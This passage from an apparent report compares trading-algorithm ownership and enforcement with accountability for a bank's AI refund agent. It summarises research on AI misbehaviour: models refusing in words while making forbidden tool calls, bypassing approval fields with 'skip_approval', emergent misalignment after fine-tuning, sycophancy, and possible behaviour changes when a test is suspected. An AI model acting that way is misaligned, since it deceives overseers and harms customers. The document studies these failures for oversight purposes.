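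These findings are moderately encouraging. The FCA mostly referred to "most", "many" or "some" firms without giving numbers, and it examined procedures and records, which cannot show whether a named owner ever prevented a loss. The firms also had a strong reason to track their algorithms, because a faulty one would lose their own money. A bank that lets an agent answer complaints may not notice the agent's mistakes as quickly.

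### What changed in 2026

On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA proposed abolishing the certification regime, the largest change proposed that year. The FCA had already removed overlapping certifications from 10 July, which accounted for about 15% of certified roles. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), about 139,000 people perform about 261,000 certification functions, and the FCA expects the whole package to reduce firms' annual compliance costs by £229.9 million. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes could take effect in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the necessary legislation.

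The algorithmic trading function would disappear with the rest of the regime, so firms would no longer need a formal certificate that the person approving an algorithm was fit to do so. They would still have to check that the relevant staff were competent and suitable, but the FCA acknowledged that regulators might have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. The requirement for a designated person to authorise deployment is in RTS 6, and the expectation that each algorithm has an owner is in SS5/18, so neither depends on the certificates.

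From 3 April 2028, the FCA's *PS26/15* (2026) will also reduce the number of fields in transaction reports from 65 to 52. The fields for investment and execution decisions will apparently remain, because the FCA is adding a new code for them. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) explains that trading venues will be able to report that a human made the decision without identifying the person.

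In the EU, the markets regulator ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to help national supervisors apply the existing rules more consistently. It covers governance, testing, outsourcing and the use of AI in trading algorithms, but it is not binding and does not apply to UK firms. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should guard against small changes that together materially alter a model's output without anyone testing the result. Supervisors should also assess how firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA evidently thinks the existing rules can accommodate AI in trading algorithms, but these algorithms are still used to trade, and their orders still have to pass the same pre-trade controls.

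### Why the scheme suits trading algorithms

An owner can reasonably promise that others will use a program as intended if its purpose is narrow. The program that splits share orders cannot write to a customer or change an address, and its approved scope fits on one line of a table. Many firms in the FCA's review scrutinised a well-established algorithm as closely as a new one before using it in another market, which they could do because a change of market was obvious. The refund agent has six tools and three prompts. An entry that described its purpose as "helps customers" would be accurate, but the owner would learn very little from it about what the agent was not supposed to do.

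The firm must also be able to list each algorithm's versions. Trading software normally changes when someone releases new code, so the firm can test, approve and assign an identifier to each release. This was already harder for firms that bought algorithms from suppliers, because they knew less about how the algorithms had been developed. A bank that rents a general-purpose model similarly depends on a supplier, and its own staff can change the agent's behaviour by editing a paragraph of instructions in English.

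Numeric limits make ownership manageable. A pre-trade control can reject an order for being too large without any information about why the program generated it. Nobody could follow thousands of decisions a day, but a person can choose a limit and make sure it works. A £50 limit built into the refund tool would work the same way, but it would not stop the agent from refunding £40 to a customer whose complaint has no merit. To know that the payment is wrong, someone has to read the complaint, which is the job the bank gave to the agent.

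## What enforcement after trading-algorithm failures shows

After a serious trading failure, regulators often publish a detailed account of who did what, so readers can ask whether a named owner would have changed the outcome. Four of the most useful cases involve the financial firms Knight Capital, Citigroup and Two Sigma, and a programmer, Jitesh Thakkar. Of the three firms, only Citigroup was supervised by the PRA and therefore expected to have an owner for every trading algorithm. All three firms settled, so no court tested the regulators' accounts of the firms' conduct.

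### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US trading in listed shares. On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, its order router sent millions of unintended orders. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

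The router took a customer's order, the "parent", and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had traded the full amount. A function called Power Peg had once done the same. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the router could still call it. In 2005 staff moved the counter that stopped Power Peg and did not test whether the function still worked.

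In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, which would have made the reuse harmless, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

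Orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position of $3.15 billion in others, and lost more than $460 million.

Several people had a chance to prevent this or cut it short. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to the router, and the monitoring screen did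 not display it. The technology team then tried to fix the live system by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Ten months earlier, a Knight trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to quote live prices. The firm fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

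In October 2013 the SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant. This was the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013), which requires brokers to control the risks of their access to exchanges. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, and the order included no action against any individual.

Yet the market access rule already required Knight's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls complied with it. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate making only the weaker claim that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake. Nine people had therefore put their names to the controls less than five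 months before the failure, but the reviews behind their signatures had never covered the possibility that the router might malfunction.

An owner of the router itself might have done better. Someone who expected to answer for each installation would have had a reason to want a second technician, and could have limited the loss if they had authority to disconnect the router. Power Peg is a harder problem because it had been out of use for nine years, and whoever had once looked after it could easily have changed jobs. The PRA's decommissioning process would at least have required someone to decide what to do with it. The refund tool that the cards department forgot to switch off poses a similar danger, because nobody is using it but the agent can still call it.

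### Citigroup and the limit that London did not have

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field and created a basket worth $444 billion.

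The trader did check the total before continuing. According to the FCA's final notice, the field the trader looked at showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The outside price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of minus one, and the screen displayed minus 58 million. The trader expected that figure, but without the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value.

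A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft blocks", which a trader could override, and this trader overrode them all without reading the full list. "Hard blocks", which a trader could not override, stopped 58 of the 349 share orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

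After seven more orders failed, $189 billion of orders reached an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Controls inside the algorithmic trading system suspended $163 billion of these as they began to trade. The trader noticed a strange position on a risk screen and cancelled the rest. By then, the algorithm had run for about 14 minutes and sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. A European share index had briefly fallen just over 4% from its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

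None of the people whose job was to watch for such errors caught this one. The team that normally monitored the trading desks' own orders was on leave and had handed over to a desk that usually handled clients' orders. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. As the market fell, its staff phoned colleagues and checked newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team saw few of the warnings because its system had filtered out most of them. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

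The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk used the same order system without that block. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident.

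The PRA's expectation that firms assign owners to algorithms and risk controls had been in force for almost four years when Citigroup sold the shares. The algorithm did what Citigroup expected. Its owner could have shown regulators a sound design, good tests and a valid approval, and the bank would still have made the sale. The fault was in the system that fed the algorithm and in the lack of a control. A register of controls does not list missing ones, so nobody would have been named as the owner of this one. Someone responsible for the whole route from the trader's screen to the exchange would have been better placed to notice the gap, especially if they had compared London's controls with New York's. The PRA found that Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and never tested an order's complete path through them.

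Citigroup also gave people responsibility for particular controls, with mixed results. Each year the owner of a mandatory trading control had to justify its threshold or propose a new one, and a risk team was supposed to challenge the answer. An external review in 2022 found that the previous year's exercise had missed a threshold that the bank had recorded wrongly. Evidence that the risk team had challenged owners was sometimes missing, and some controls in the order system were missing from the inventory.

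The PRA's notice also describes changes made without the approval or knowledge of people who should have been involved. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of electronic price quotes, including 31 increases. Each needed approval from an internal council, but the traders did not know that. In November 2020, nobody told the desk that a software release intended for clients' orders had also changed how the bank's own baskets traded, which led to a small loss.

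A more serious example began in January 2021, when Citigroup staff switched off what they thought was a duplicate check and a software bug disabled several other controls with it. In May the order router began sending about 600 orders a second for one share, and it sent more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed first, and Citigroup's monitors received no alert because the control that would have triggered it was disabled. An owner who relied on alerts would have received none for four months and might reasonably have assumed that nothing was wrong.

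In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.88 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) described the PRA's action as its first under its algorithmic trading rules. Neither regulator penalised the trader or a senior manager in its notice.

### Two Sigma and the developer who changed his own models

Two Sigma is a New York investment manager that uses computer models to forecast the prices of securities. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that two of the firm's companies had settled charges of failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in those models, and of related compliance and supervision failures. Employees had recognised the vulnerabilities by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million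 to the affected funds and accounts. The settlement also covered breaches of a rule protecting whistleblowers, so the penalties were not entirely for the model failures.

Eight months later, the SEC charged an employee, Jian Wu, who had created or helped create at least 14 of the models. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu secretly changed these models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of Two Sigma's other models, while telling the firm that their forecasts were unique.

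A forecast that only repeats another gives an investment firm no new information. A firm that mistakes the copy for independent evidence may put more money on the same prediction than it intended. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in amounts and concentrations that differed from its strategies, harming certain clients by at least $165 million. Wu's pay depended partly on his models, and Stempel, reporting for Reuters, put Wu's alleged gain at $23.5 million.

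Two Sigma dismissed Wu in 2024. On the day the SEC later sued him, federal prosecutors announced his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* describes him as a fugitive. The SEC wants the court to make him repay his gains, impose a civil penalty and bar him from working with investment advisers. No arrest, trial or judgment appears to have followed by December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

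If Two Sigma had needed a named owner for each of the 14 models, Wu would have been an obvious candidate because he had helped to build them and knew how they worked. But according to the SEC, he was also corrupting them, so the firm would have given responsibility for the models to the wrong person. Naming him would have helped investigators find him afterwards, but they found him without it. It would have been more useful to require a colleague to approve each change to a model's parameters, the numerical settings that shape its forecasts. It would also have been more useful to give the known weakness an owner and a deadline, and to have someone senior ask why it was still open in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

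The refund agent's shortened prompt was an innocent change, but it would have been just as hard to see from outside, because in both cases the system kept running under the same name while someone altered what it did. An annual review would have given Wu months between inspections, and he would presumably have answered the reviewer's questions himself.

### Jitesh Thakkar and a tool for somebody else

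Thakkar ran a small software company in the Chicago area. One of its customers was Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in the US in 2016 to fraud and spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Thakkar's company built Sarao a trading program that could keep his orders at the back of the queue, where they were less likely to trade.

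Sarao had asked for the function and it did what he wanted, so the design did not result from a fault or an unauthorised change. Only he could have decided not to spoof with it, although Thakkar could have refused to build it or asked more about its purpose.

In 2018 US prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. To convict him, they had to prove that he knew about Sarao's scheme and meant to help with it, not just that he wrote the program. At his 2019 trial in Chicago, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy and the jury could not agree on the other charges, which prosecutors then dropped. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had also brought a civil case, which ended in 2020 with an order against Thakkar's company.

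A rule requiring the program to have an owner would have correctly identified Sarao as responsible, since he commissioned it, used it and decided what it was for, but it would not have prevented anything. He worked alone, with nobody to question his request for the program. Inside a bank, the same request would have needed independent approval, and a compliance officer might have asked why a trader wanted orders that were unlikely to be filled.

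The case also shows the difference between supplying a tool and deciding how to use it. A company that rents out a general-purpose model knows even less about each customer's purposes than Thakkar knew about Sarao's. If prosecutors could not convict Thakkar, who wrote a special function for a single trader, a criminal case against a model's developer over a customer's misuse would be very difficult without strong evidence of knowledge. An ownership rule does not have to require proof of knowledge. It can require an employee to ask sensible questions and treat a failure to ask them as a breach.

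### Firms pay, and individuals face charges

| Case | What changed or went wrong | Who could have stopped it | Who faced action | Would a named owner have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | New code missed one server and activated an old function | A second technician; staff who received the emails; anyone able to disconnect the router | The firm: $12 million | Probably, with power over installations and shutdown |
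| Citigroup | A trader entered the wrong quantity, and London lacked a limit on basket size | The trader; monitoring staff; whoever set limits for London | The firm: £61.6 million in total | An owner of the algorithm, no; an owner of the whole order path, perhaps |
| Two Sigma | A developer allegedly changed models in secret | Managers who knew of the weakness; an independent reviewer of changes | The firm: $90 million, partly for another matter. The developer: charged, with no known outcome | Not if the developer was the owner |
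| Thakkar | Nothing failed; a trader used a custom tool to spoof | The trader; perhaps the programmer | The programmer: acquitted on one charge, others dropped. His company: a civil order | It would have identified the trader |

The cases fit the view that regulators mostly punish firms for weak controls. Knight, Citigroup and Two Sigma all paid penalties without regulators having to show that any particular employee was at fault. Regulators could base their cases on missing procedures, poor testing or weaknesses the firms had known about for years. Even Thakkar's company ended up with an order against it after the criminal case against him collapsed.

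Part of the explanation is that the law puts these duties on firms. The US market access rule applies to brokers, and the PRA's rules on algorithmic trading apply to the firms it supervises, so it would be surprising if cases under those rules ended with fines on technicians.

It is also hard to build a case against one person when many people each contributed a little. At Citigroup, someone had not given London the limit that New York had, other people had designed a pop-up that was easy to dismiss, and the client desk had loosened a threshold and later ignored the alerts. The trader made the original mistake but was also the first to notice it. Fining the trader alone would have been unfair and would have taught the bank very little about its systems. The refund agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

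Penalties on firms do not always produce prompt repairs. The PRA repeatedly told Citigroup between 2018 and 2021 that its trading controls fell short. In November 2019 it fined several Citigroup companies £43.9 million for other failures in systems and controls. Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems that its own auditors and compliance reviewers had identified, but in May 2022 the London desk still had no limit on the total value of a basket. The senior managers regime was in force throughout that period, and its threat of personal sanctions did not get the limit installed either. This weakens an otherwise reasonable argument for individual accountability, that a named executive would have moved faster.

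Regulators and prosecutors seem to pursue individuals mainly for deliberate acts, but the evidence is thinner. They accused both Wu and Thakkar of taking part in deception. Knight's chief executive had signed a defective certificate by mistake, and the SEC fined only the company. But the PRA's fine on Carlos Abarca over TSB's migration did not depend on dishonesty, so British regulators can punish a senior manager for carelessness. In the four cases, nobody below that level was penalised for being a careless owner.

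Not everyone the authorities pursued was punished. Thakkar went free and Wu has not faced trial. Of the individuals in these four cases, only Sarao, the trader who carried out the deception, is known to have received a criminal punishment. The firms paid all the public penalties for weak controls. Employers may also have dismissed people, cut their bonuses or moved them to other jobs, though such decisions rarely become public. These consequences could matter more to a mid-level owner than a distant regulator does.

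We cannot tell from four cases how often any of this happens, or whether naming owners reduces failures. All four went wrong badly enough to reach a regulator or a court. When an owner notices a bad installation and cancels it, no regulator publishes a notice, so the record would over-represent failures even if ownership worked well. A fair test would compare the number of incidents, including small ones, at similar firms with and without named owners. The four cases also come from two countries with different laws, so it is risky to treat the lack of individual penalties as a single pattern.

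We also can't infer from the Citigroup notices that regulators looked at the bank's senior managers and decided they had acted reasonably. Regulators may have investigated people and dropped the matter, or never opened an investigation. They don't have to explain in a notice to a firm why nobody else received one.

### No comparable case over an AI system yet

There appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a regulator or court sanctioned a named person for failing to control an AI system. Wu's case is similar in that it concerns forecasting models, but he is accused of fraud, and no regulator or court has sanctioned him. In November 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three people of using AI to defraud companies of $129 million, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*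 (2026). They too are accused of deliberate wrongdoing rather than of failing to supervise an AI system.

The absence of a case is weak evidence of how regulators will treat the owners of AI agents. The SEC took more than a year to conclude its case against Knight, the British regulators took two years over Citigroup, and the PRA took five to fine Abarca. Agents are still new in retail finance, so even a serious failure in 2026 might not lead to a published penalty until 2028 or later. Until then, a bank deciding who should own its refund agent has to work from cases about older software. In those cases, the firm normally paid the penalty, and regulators usually didn't publish their reasons for sparing individuals.

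## How an agent's behaviour changes with its prompt, tools, memory and training

Trading software normally does the same thing each time it receives the same data, so regulators could trace the failures at Knight and Citigroup to particular pieces of code, settings and keystrokes. An AI agent's failures are harder to trace. The bank's refund agent could start paying the wrong customers because somebody had changed its prompt, tools, memory or model, but it could also do so when nobody had changed anything.

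### Prompts

The best-known examples come from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered Grok's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Gizmodo reported that Grok then answered innocuous questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it said this change was unauthorised and had circumvented that process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) noted that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

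In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Its prompt now told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model. It said an update to other code had reactivated obsolete instructions for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). In Knight's failure, too, an update revived something the firm thought it had retired.

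These incidents don't show how much a prompt normally matters. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured the effect on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model was given simulated tools in fields such as finance and law, then asked for things that the field's rules forbade. The system prompt ended with a warning to check that every action was authorised, with encouragement to call tools proactively, or with neither. Changing only this ending shifted the rate at which a model avoided forbidden tool calls by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. Many of the requests used known tricks for getting round safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence of how a rewording would affect ordinary complaints.

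The prompt is the easiest part of an agent to inspect because it is plain text, and the bank can compare today's version with yesterday's if somebody saved both. The effect of a new sentence is harder to predict. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a line to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. The company ran broader tests while investigating users' complaints, and one showed a 3% drop. It removed the line four days after release.

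### Tools and permissions

Without a refund tool, the agent can at worst promise money that it cannot pay. Once the cards department switches the tool on, the same model can make the payment. Tools can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read account records and write to customers can send one customer's details to another. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which attacks that combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

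A model with tools may also go along with requests it would otherwise refuse. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put 384 harmful requests to each of five open models, first in an ordinary chat and then with tools. A tool call counted as unsafe if, for example, the model left a required approval field empty or filled it with "skip_approval". Of the requests a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools.

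The comparison is imperfect because the second version of each request also named the tools, and all five models are weaker than those a bank would probably rent today. But Cartagena and Teixeira saw a similar split in stronger models. Even with the warning in the prompt, they recorded 219 cases in which a model refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. A tester who read only the agent's messages would have marked those cases as safe.

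The bank can easily see changes to tools and permissions because the list is short and software enforces it, but someone has to look. Anyone who compared the list with what the cards department was supposed to be using would have noticed the department's forgotten trial.

### Memory and retrieved text

Memory can change while the agent is working. The refund agent saves notes, searches policy files and reads whatever customers send. The model receives all of this alongside its prompt, so any of it can affect the agent's next action without a release that someone could approve.

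In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of retrieved text. They kept the model, system prompt, tools and permissions the same, and added only "skills", which are reusable instructions for jobs such as uploading a file or completing a transaction. None of the skills contained anything harmful. Across five models and three sets of tasks, success on legitimate requests rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points.

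In one example, the researchers asked an agent to microwave a mobile phone. It refused without the skills, but with them it recognised the danger and switched the microwave on anyway. Of the 151 cases that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe cases became safe.

The researchers then refined the skills over 100 rounds, using feedback from harmless tasks only. Performance on those tasks improved by another 9.6 points on average, and unsafe actions rose by another 4.9. A bank that let its refund agent learn from closed complaints would be doing something similar, and its reports would show the agent getting better at its job. The models were fairly small, and larger ones might be less affected. Even so, the bank could investigate a rise in unsafe actions only if it had kept the text the agent retrieved for each case.

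### Fine-tuning

Further training can change behaviour that the training examples did not cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

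The rate depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, did not show the effect in the original tests, so insecure code alone did not seem to be enough to cause it.

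Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both among the largest. In five of the seven affected training runs, they could avoid it entirely by stopping earlier, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a decline in all four large models it covers. The effect looks real, but it depends on the model and on how long training continues.

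A bank would probably train its refund agent on records of complaints that staff had handled well rather than on insecure code, so experiments with harmless training data are more relevant. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless examples of agents completing tasks. After this training, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, completed 84% of legitimate tasks, up from 51%. On a separate set of harmful programming tasks, it carried out 78%, up from 50%, and refused 3%, down from 20%.

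A test of whether the agent did its job would have shown only the improvement. Such a test would also have missed a problem reported in *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI-written code. Training on material other than code led models to write code with more security flaws, even though the code worked as well as before or better.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) indicates that an agent's safety training can survive later training for helpfulness, although the researchers had expected a dramatic decline. A bank always knows that it has fine-tuned a model, because it had to assemble the examples and pay for the training. But nobody can read the altered model as they would read a prompt, so the bank has to test it to find out how its behaviour has changed.

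### Updates from the supplier

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was clearly more sycophantic than the last. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the update from being released. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began restoring the previous version,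 which took about a day.

OpenAI thought several changes had caused the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally did so. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so a business whose staff used ChatGPT would have had no reason to run its own checks that week.

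Suppliers can also change an agent without changing its model. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, then reversed the decision a month later after complaints. Later in March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic struggled at first to distinguish users' complaints from normal variation in feedback.

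These changes affected Claude Code and a toolkit for building agents, but not Anthropic's API, which other firms' software uses to send requests directly to a model. A refund agent that a bank had built on the API would not have been affected, but one built with the toolkit might have been, even though bank staff would have described both as running on the same model.

Customers can sometimes detect such a change from their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun to edit code more often before researching the problem. Anthropic's account did not confirm everything in her audit, but it described similar symptoms.

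### The same agent, run twice

Even if the bank froze every part of the configuration, the agent could still refund a customer on Monday and refuse an identical claim on Tuesday. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and a small difference early in a task can lead to a different plan.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5 a set of ordinary computer tasks and had it attempt each one ten times (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*). It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so on roughly 42% it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A manager who watched one successful demonstration could not have known whether the agent would complete that task every time.

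Switching off the randomness does not reliably make an agent more consistent. When the researchers did this with three smaller models, two became more consistent and one became less so. Clearer instructions helped more. After the researchers spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 because its results are predictable. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Averaged over all tasks, the scores remained low for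 every model, and about two years of progress in ability had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

Some of the tasks came from a simulated airline's customer service desk, where agents could issue refunds and change bookings. The most common violation in these tasks was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare, but the airline test contained only 26 tasks.

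The best of the more recent models are also more consistent. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes a test in which models answered 226 questions about satellite records three times each. The six leading models gave both right and wrong answers on 11 to 28 of the questions, whereas GPT-6 Luna did so on 100. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. It compared single answers with results across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question.

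| Test | Model | Right on a single try, on average | Right on every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5 | 58% | 45% (three tries) |
| Computer tasks, same test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% (three tries) |
| Satellite records, *EarthRecord* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% (three tries) |
| Satellite records, same test | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% (three tries) |
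| Easy questions, Kelly and colleagues | Top five models | 96% to 98% | 86% (repeated tries and variants) |

The tests differ too much to compare their rows directly. Kelly and colleagues also built their exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and most of the remaining errors involved images, which a refund agent may rarely need to interpret. Within each test, though, the single-try figure overstated how dependable a model was. It did so slightly for Claude Opus 5.5 and by a large margin for Claude Haiku 5.5, the kind of smaller model a bank might choose to save money on routine complaints.

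Single scores can also hide differences between models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the gap between the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol was small enough to be due to chance. When the test was repeated, Astra solved all 25 problems in every run, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

### What a test before approval can miss

Suppose the bank tests its agent on 300 sample complaints and finds no wrong refunds. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, a test of that size would still produce no wrong refunds about one time in 20. The bank can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. If the agent handles 10,000 complaints a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 wrong refunds.

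That calculation assumes that the samples resemble real complaints. Dubiński and colleagues showed that this kind of assumption can fail badly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of code, which resembled the insecure part of the training, a model whose training mixture contained 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model answered general questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

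These were small, artificial experiments, and a bank's training data should contain nothing so strange. But nobody at the bank would have thought to ask about fishing. Even ordinary rewording can matter, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many models succeeded with one phrasing of a request and failed with another that meant the same thing. Models may also behave differently when the input suggests a test, so a good result before approval is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

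More samples, repeated runs and reworded requests would improve the bank's test, but they would not cover a policy document added next month or a model version the supplier has yet to release. The original result cannot show whether the agent is safe after such a change. When a change should trigger a new approval is a separate problem.

### What stays stable, and what permissions can limit

Much of an agent's behaviour carries over from one setting to another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models used directly with the same models inside three kinds of agent software. Across four tests combined, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct use, about 75% in two of the agent set-ups, and 68.6% in the third, known as map-reduce. A firm that switched between the two similar set-ups would have seen little change in the overall rate, although differences on individual tests were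 larger.

Models' stated opinions are fairly stable too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire ten times, then repeated it with every item reworded. The average scores barely moved. On a separate set of positions, models contradicted themselves 13% of the time on average and disagreed with one another 22% of the time. Self-contradiction ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These results are evidence that models have lasting tendencies, but the experiments with tools suggest that a model's answers to questions are an imperfect guide to its actions.

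Permissions work even when the agent's behaviour changes. Cartagena and Teixeira ran some of their tests with software that blocked forbidden tool calls. The models attempted those calls just as often as before, but all six leaked less private information. Zhang and colleagues added a check on each proposed action before the agent could carry it out. Unsafe actions fell by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks, and the agents kept some of the improvement that the skills had brought to legitimate work.

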